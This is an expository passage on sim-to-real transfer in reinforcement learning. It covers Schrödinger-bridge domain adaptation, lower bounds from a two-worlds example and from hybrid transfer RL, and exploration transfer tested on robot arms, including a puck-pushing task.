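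The method relies on a *Schrödinger bridge*, the random process that carries one given probability distribution into another while staying as close as possible, in KL divergence, to a reference process such as Brownian motion. Learning a bridge doesn't require matched pairs of samples, which is useful here because nobody has recorded the same action from the same state in both domains.

Zhang and Guo write each transition as one long list of numbers containing s, a and s'. They train one network to move source transitions towards the target's and another to move them back. Training alternates between two operations. One connects samples from the two distributions with random paths, and the other fits the networks to the average direction of those paths. During policy training, the method then handles each simulated step as follows:

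1. Pass the transition through the bridge and take the new next state, s̃'.
2. Compute the reward with a model R(s, s̃') trained on source data, which uses only the two states.
3. Update the policy, which started as an imitation of the demonstrations.

A reward model that doesn't take the action as input makes sense here, since the same action may achieve more or less in the target domain than in the simulator. But this model assumes that two successive states determine the reward, which is a problem if the reward depends on effort.

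A less obvious risk is that the bridge could raise the policy's reward for poor actions. The expert's transitions differ from the learner's partly because the expert visits better states and chooses better actions. DARC's second classifier is meant to remove this kind of imbalance, but the bridge matches whole transitions, so it could change the result of a poor action into something more like the expert's result. The bridge favors short paths between distributions, which should limit this problem but doesn't rule it out.

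With the latch, the demonstrations would show it opening, which no penalty can do. The bridge might even learn to turn a closed latch into an open one. But the reward model has no examples of an open latch from the source, so its score for that outcome would be unreliable. The policy still couldn't explore what lies behind the latch in the simulator, so it would depend on what it had learned by imitation.

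### Two worlds that one simulator cannot tell apart

All the methods above try to make better use of the simulator. A robot can also start from the simulator's best policy and explore reality with random deviations, but this can't efficiently reduce the loss much below ε_sim, the largest mismatch between the simulator and reality in total variation. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove this lower bound using an example with one simulator and two possible real worlds.

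There are two states, s₁ and s₂, and two actions, A and B. The agent starts in s₁. Until the second-last step, A keeps it in s₁ and B sends it to s₂, where it stays and earns nothing more. On the second-last step, the dynamics in s₁ are different:

- In the simulator, both actions lead to s₁ with probability ½.
- In world 1, A leads to s₁ with probability ½ + ε_sim, and B with probability ½ − ε_sim.
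- In world 2, the two probabilities are the other way round.

Ending the episode in s₁ earns 1. Leaving early, at step h, earns ½ + ε_sim(½ − h/(4H)), slightly more than the average result of staying in the simulator. (The paper's formula gives this reward for B at every step, but its stated optimal policies require it to stop before the second-last step.) With H = 20 and ε_sim = 0.1, the average returns are:

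| Policy | Simulator | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0.549 |
| Stay, then choose A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Stay, then choose B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The simulator's best policy leaves at once and loses 0.051 in either world, about half of ε_sim. To do better, the learner must find out which world it is in, and it can do so only at the second-last step in s₁. Reaching that step in s₁ takes 18 choices of A in a row. The simulator's best policy always chooses B, so each A has to come from a random action. Even if every action is random, this happens on average once in 2^18 = 262,144 episodes. With 100 steps instead of 20, it would essentially never happen.

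Without that information, guessing is no better than leaving. A learner that stays and picks A or B by coin toss earns 0.5 in both worlds, and one that always picks A risks earning 0.4. A mismatch penalty doesn't help either, because it would lower the value of staying by another 0.02 nats, and the simulator already underestimates that value.

Learning without the simulator doesn't avoid the problem if the exploration is equally naive. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that a learner that starts from scratch and sometimes takes a random action instead of its current best one also needs exponentially many episodes in the worse of the two worlds.

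This lower bound is far below the upper bound from the simulation lemma, which allows a loss of order H²ε_sim. It also applies only to a particular way of collecting real data, so other ways might do better.

### When source data saves nothing

A second lower bound holds for every algorithm. In *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024) study a learner that can act in the target domain and also has logged data from a source domain with different dynamics. They ask whether the logged data reduces the number of target samples the learner needs to come within ε of the best return.

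In the worst case, source data reduces the number of target samples needed by at most a constant factor. Suppose the learner knows only that the two domains differ by at most α in total variation. If α is at least 48ε/H², then for any algorithm there is a source and a target for which it needs on the order of H³SA/ε² target samples to find an ε-optimal policy, where H is the horizon and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The best methods that use no source data need about the same number.

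With H = 100 and ε = 1/48, the threshold for α is only 0.0001. By the simulation lemma, a simulator that accurate gives a policy within 1 point of the best, out of a possible 100. The log therefore gives the learner a very good starting policy, but in the worst case it barely helps reduce the gap from 1 point to 0.02. That reduction depends on tiny differences in the target's dynamics that the log can't show, so the learner has to measure them where they occur.

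Knowing something about the shift can reduce the number of target samples needed. Qu and colleagues call a shift *β-separable* if, at every state and action, the two domains either agree exactly or differ by at least β. A moderate number of target samples is then enough to identify the state-action pairs where the domains agree, and the learner can use source data for those pairs. Their algorithm, HySRL, never needs more target samples than the best online methods, up to logarithmic factors, and often needs fewer. It also learned faster than a leading online method in a grid world.

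The grid world with an obstacle fits this condition perfectly, with β = 1, and so does a joint that fails completely. The condition does not help when the simulator's friction is slightly wrong, because nearly every state-action pair is then in the group that differs.

### Transferring exploration instead of a solution

In the two-worlds example, the simulator models exactly how to reach the informative step and is wrong only about what happens there. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore use the simulator to learn how to explore, then learn the task itself from real data.

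A policy trained in the simulator to visit s₁ at the second-last step will get there in every real episode. If the agent then chooses A, it ends in s₁ 60% of the time in world 1 and 40% of the time in world 2. A hundred episodes are enough to identify the correct world about 97% of the time. An agent acting randomly would need about 262,144 episodes to reach s₁ at the second-last step once.

The general algorithm works as follows:

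1. For each step h, find a set of policies that together reach every kind of situation the simulator offers at that step.
2. In the real domain, follow one of these policies up to step h, then act at random until the episode ends.
3. Fit a value function to the real data by least squares, working back from the last step, and derive a policy from it.
4. Run this policy and the simulator's best policy in the real domain, and keep whichever earns more.

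The random actions in step 2 are necessary because policies that cover the simulator may miss situations that matter in the real domain, even when the two domains are close in total variation. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that what these policies miss is at most a logarithmic number of steps away. Random search over k steps takes a number of tries exponential in k, which is polynomial when k is logarithmic.

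The theorem assumes that d numerical features of each state and action determine the next-state probabilities linearly. With A now the number of actions, it requires

ε_sim ≤ λ_min/(64dHA³),

where λ_min measures how easily policies can reach the least accessible combination of features in the simulator. The algorithm then comes within any chosen ε of the best real return, using on the order of d²H^16/ε^8 episodes, times a logarithmic factor. Unlike the simulation lemma, it sets no floor on the loss.

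The condition on ε_sim is strict, though. Because λ_min can't exceed 1/d, the simulation lemma implies that when there are two or more actions, the best policy from any simulator meeting the condition already loses less than 0.2% of the largest possible return, H. The method's proven advantage is that it removes this small remaining loss. In the two-worlds example with H = 20, ε_sim would have to be below about 0.000006, although the method clearly works there at 0.1.

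The polynomial bound on the number of episodes also describes growth rather than giving a practical estimate. For ε = 0.01 and d = 4, with constants and logarithms left out, its H^16 terms keep it above 2^H until episodes are about 177 steps long. Qu and colleagues' lower bound also still applies to the method. The gain is over the simple kinds of exploration that engineers use. More sophisticated algorithms can learn in polynomial time without a simulator, but they need computations that are rarely practical.

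### The puck test

The version for real robots replaces the formal search for coverage with a group of neural-network policies. A discriminator predicts from the robot's state which policy is acting. Each policy's reward is the task reward plus a bonus for being identifiable to the discriminator, so the policies attempt the task in different ways. They then collect data in the real world, and soft actor-critic uses it to learn the task.

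Wagenmaker and colleagues first tried this between pairs of simulators. In one test, a robot arm had to touch a small hanging ball with the tip of a chopstick, and earned a reward only on contact. The source and target differed in how far each command could move the arm and how often the arm received one. The directly transferred policy never touched the ball in the target, so it produced no reward to learn from. The exploration policies, with some random actions added, touched it only occasionally, but that was enough for the new policy to learn. In another test, an arm hammered a nail whose position and stiffness lay well outside the range used in training. Direct transfer learned this task, but more slowly than the exploration method and with a much lower final success rate.

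The task was to push a 75-millimetre-wide puck from the centre of a surface to its edge with a real Franka arm. The team trained 15 exploration policies for 20 million simulated steps, with varied table friction and noisy observations. For comparison, they tested direct transfer, in which they trained one policy to solve the task in the simulator and let it continue learning on the real arm from its own attempts. Exploration transfer solved the task in all six runs and direct transfer in none.

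Both methods learned on the real robot, so a lack of real-world training doesn't explain the difference. The directly transferred policy settled on a poor solution because its attempts seldom moved the puck usefully, while the exploration policies pushed it far more often. Six runs on one task are limited evidence, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The exploration method requires a robot that can fail many times without damage, which is easier with an arm pushing a puck than with a walking robot that may fall.
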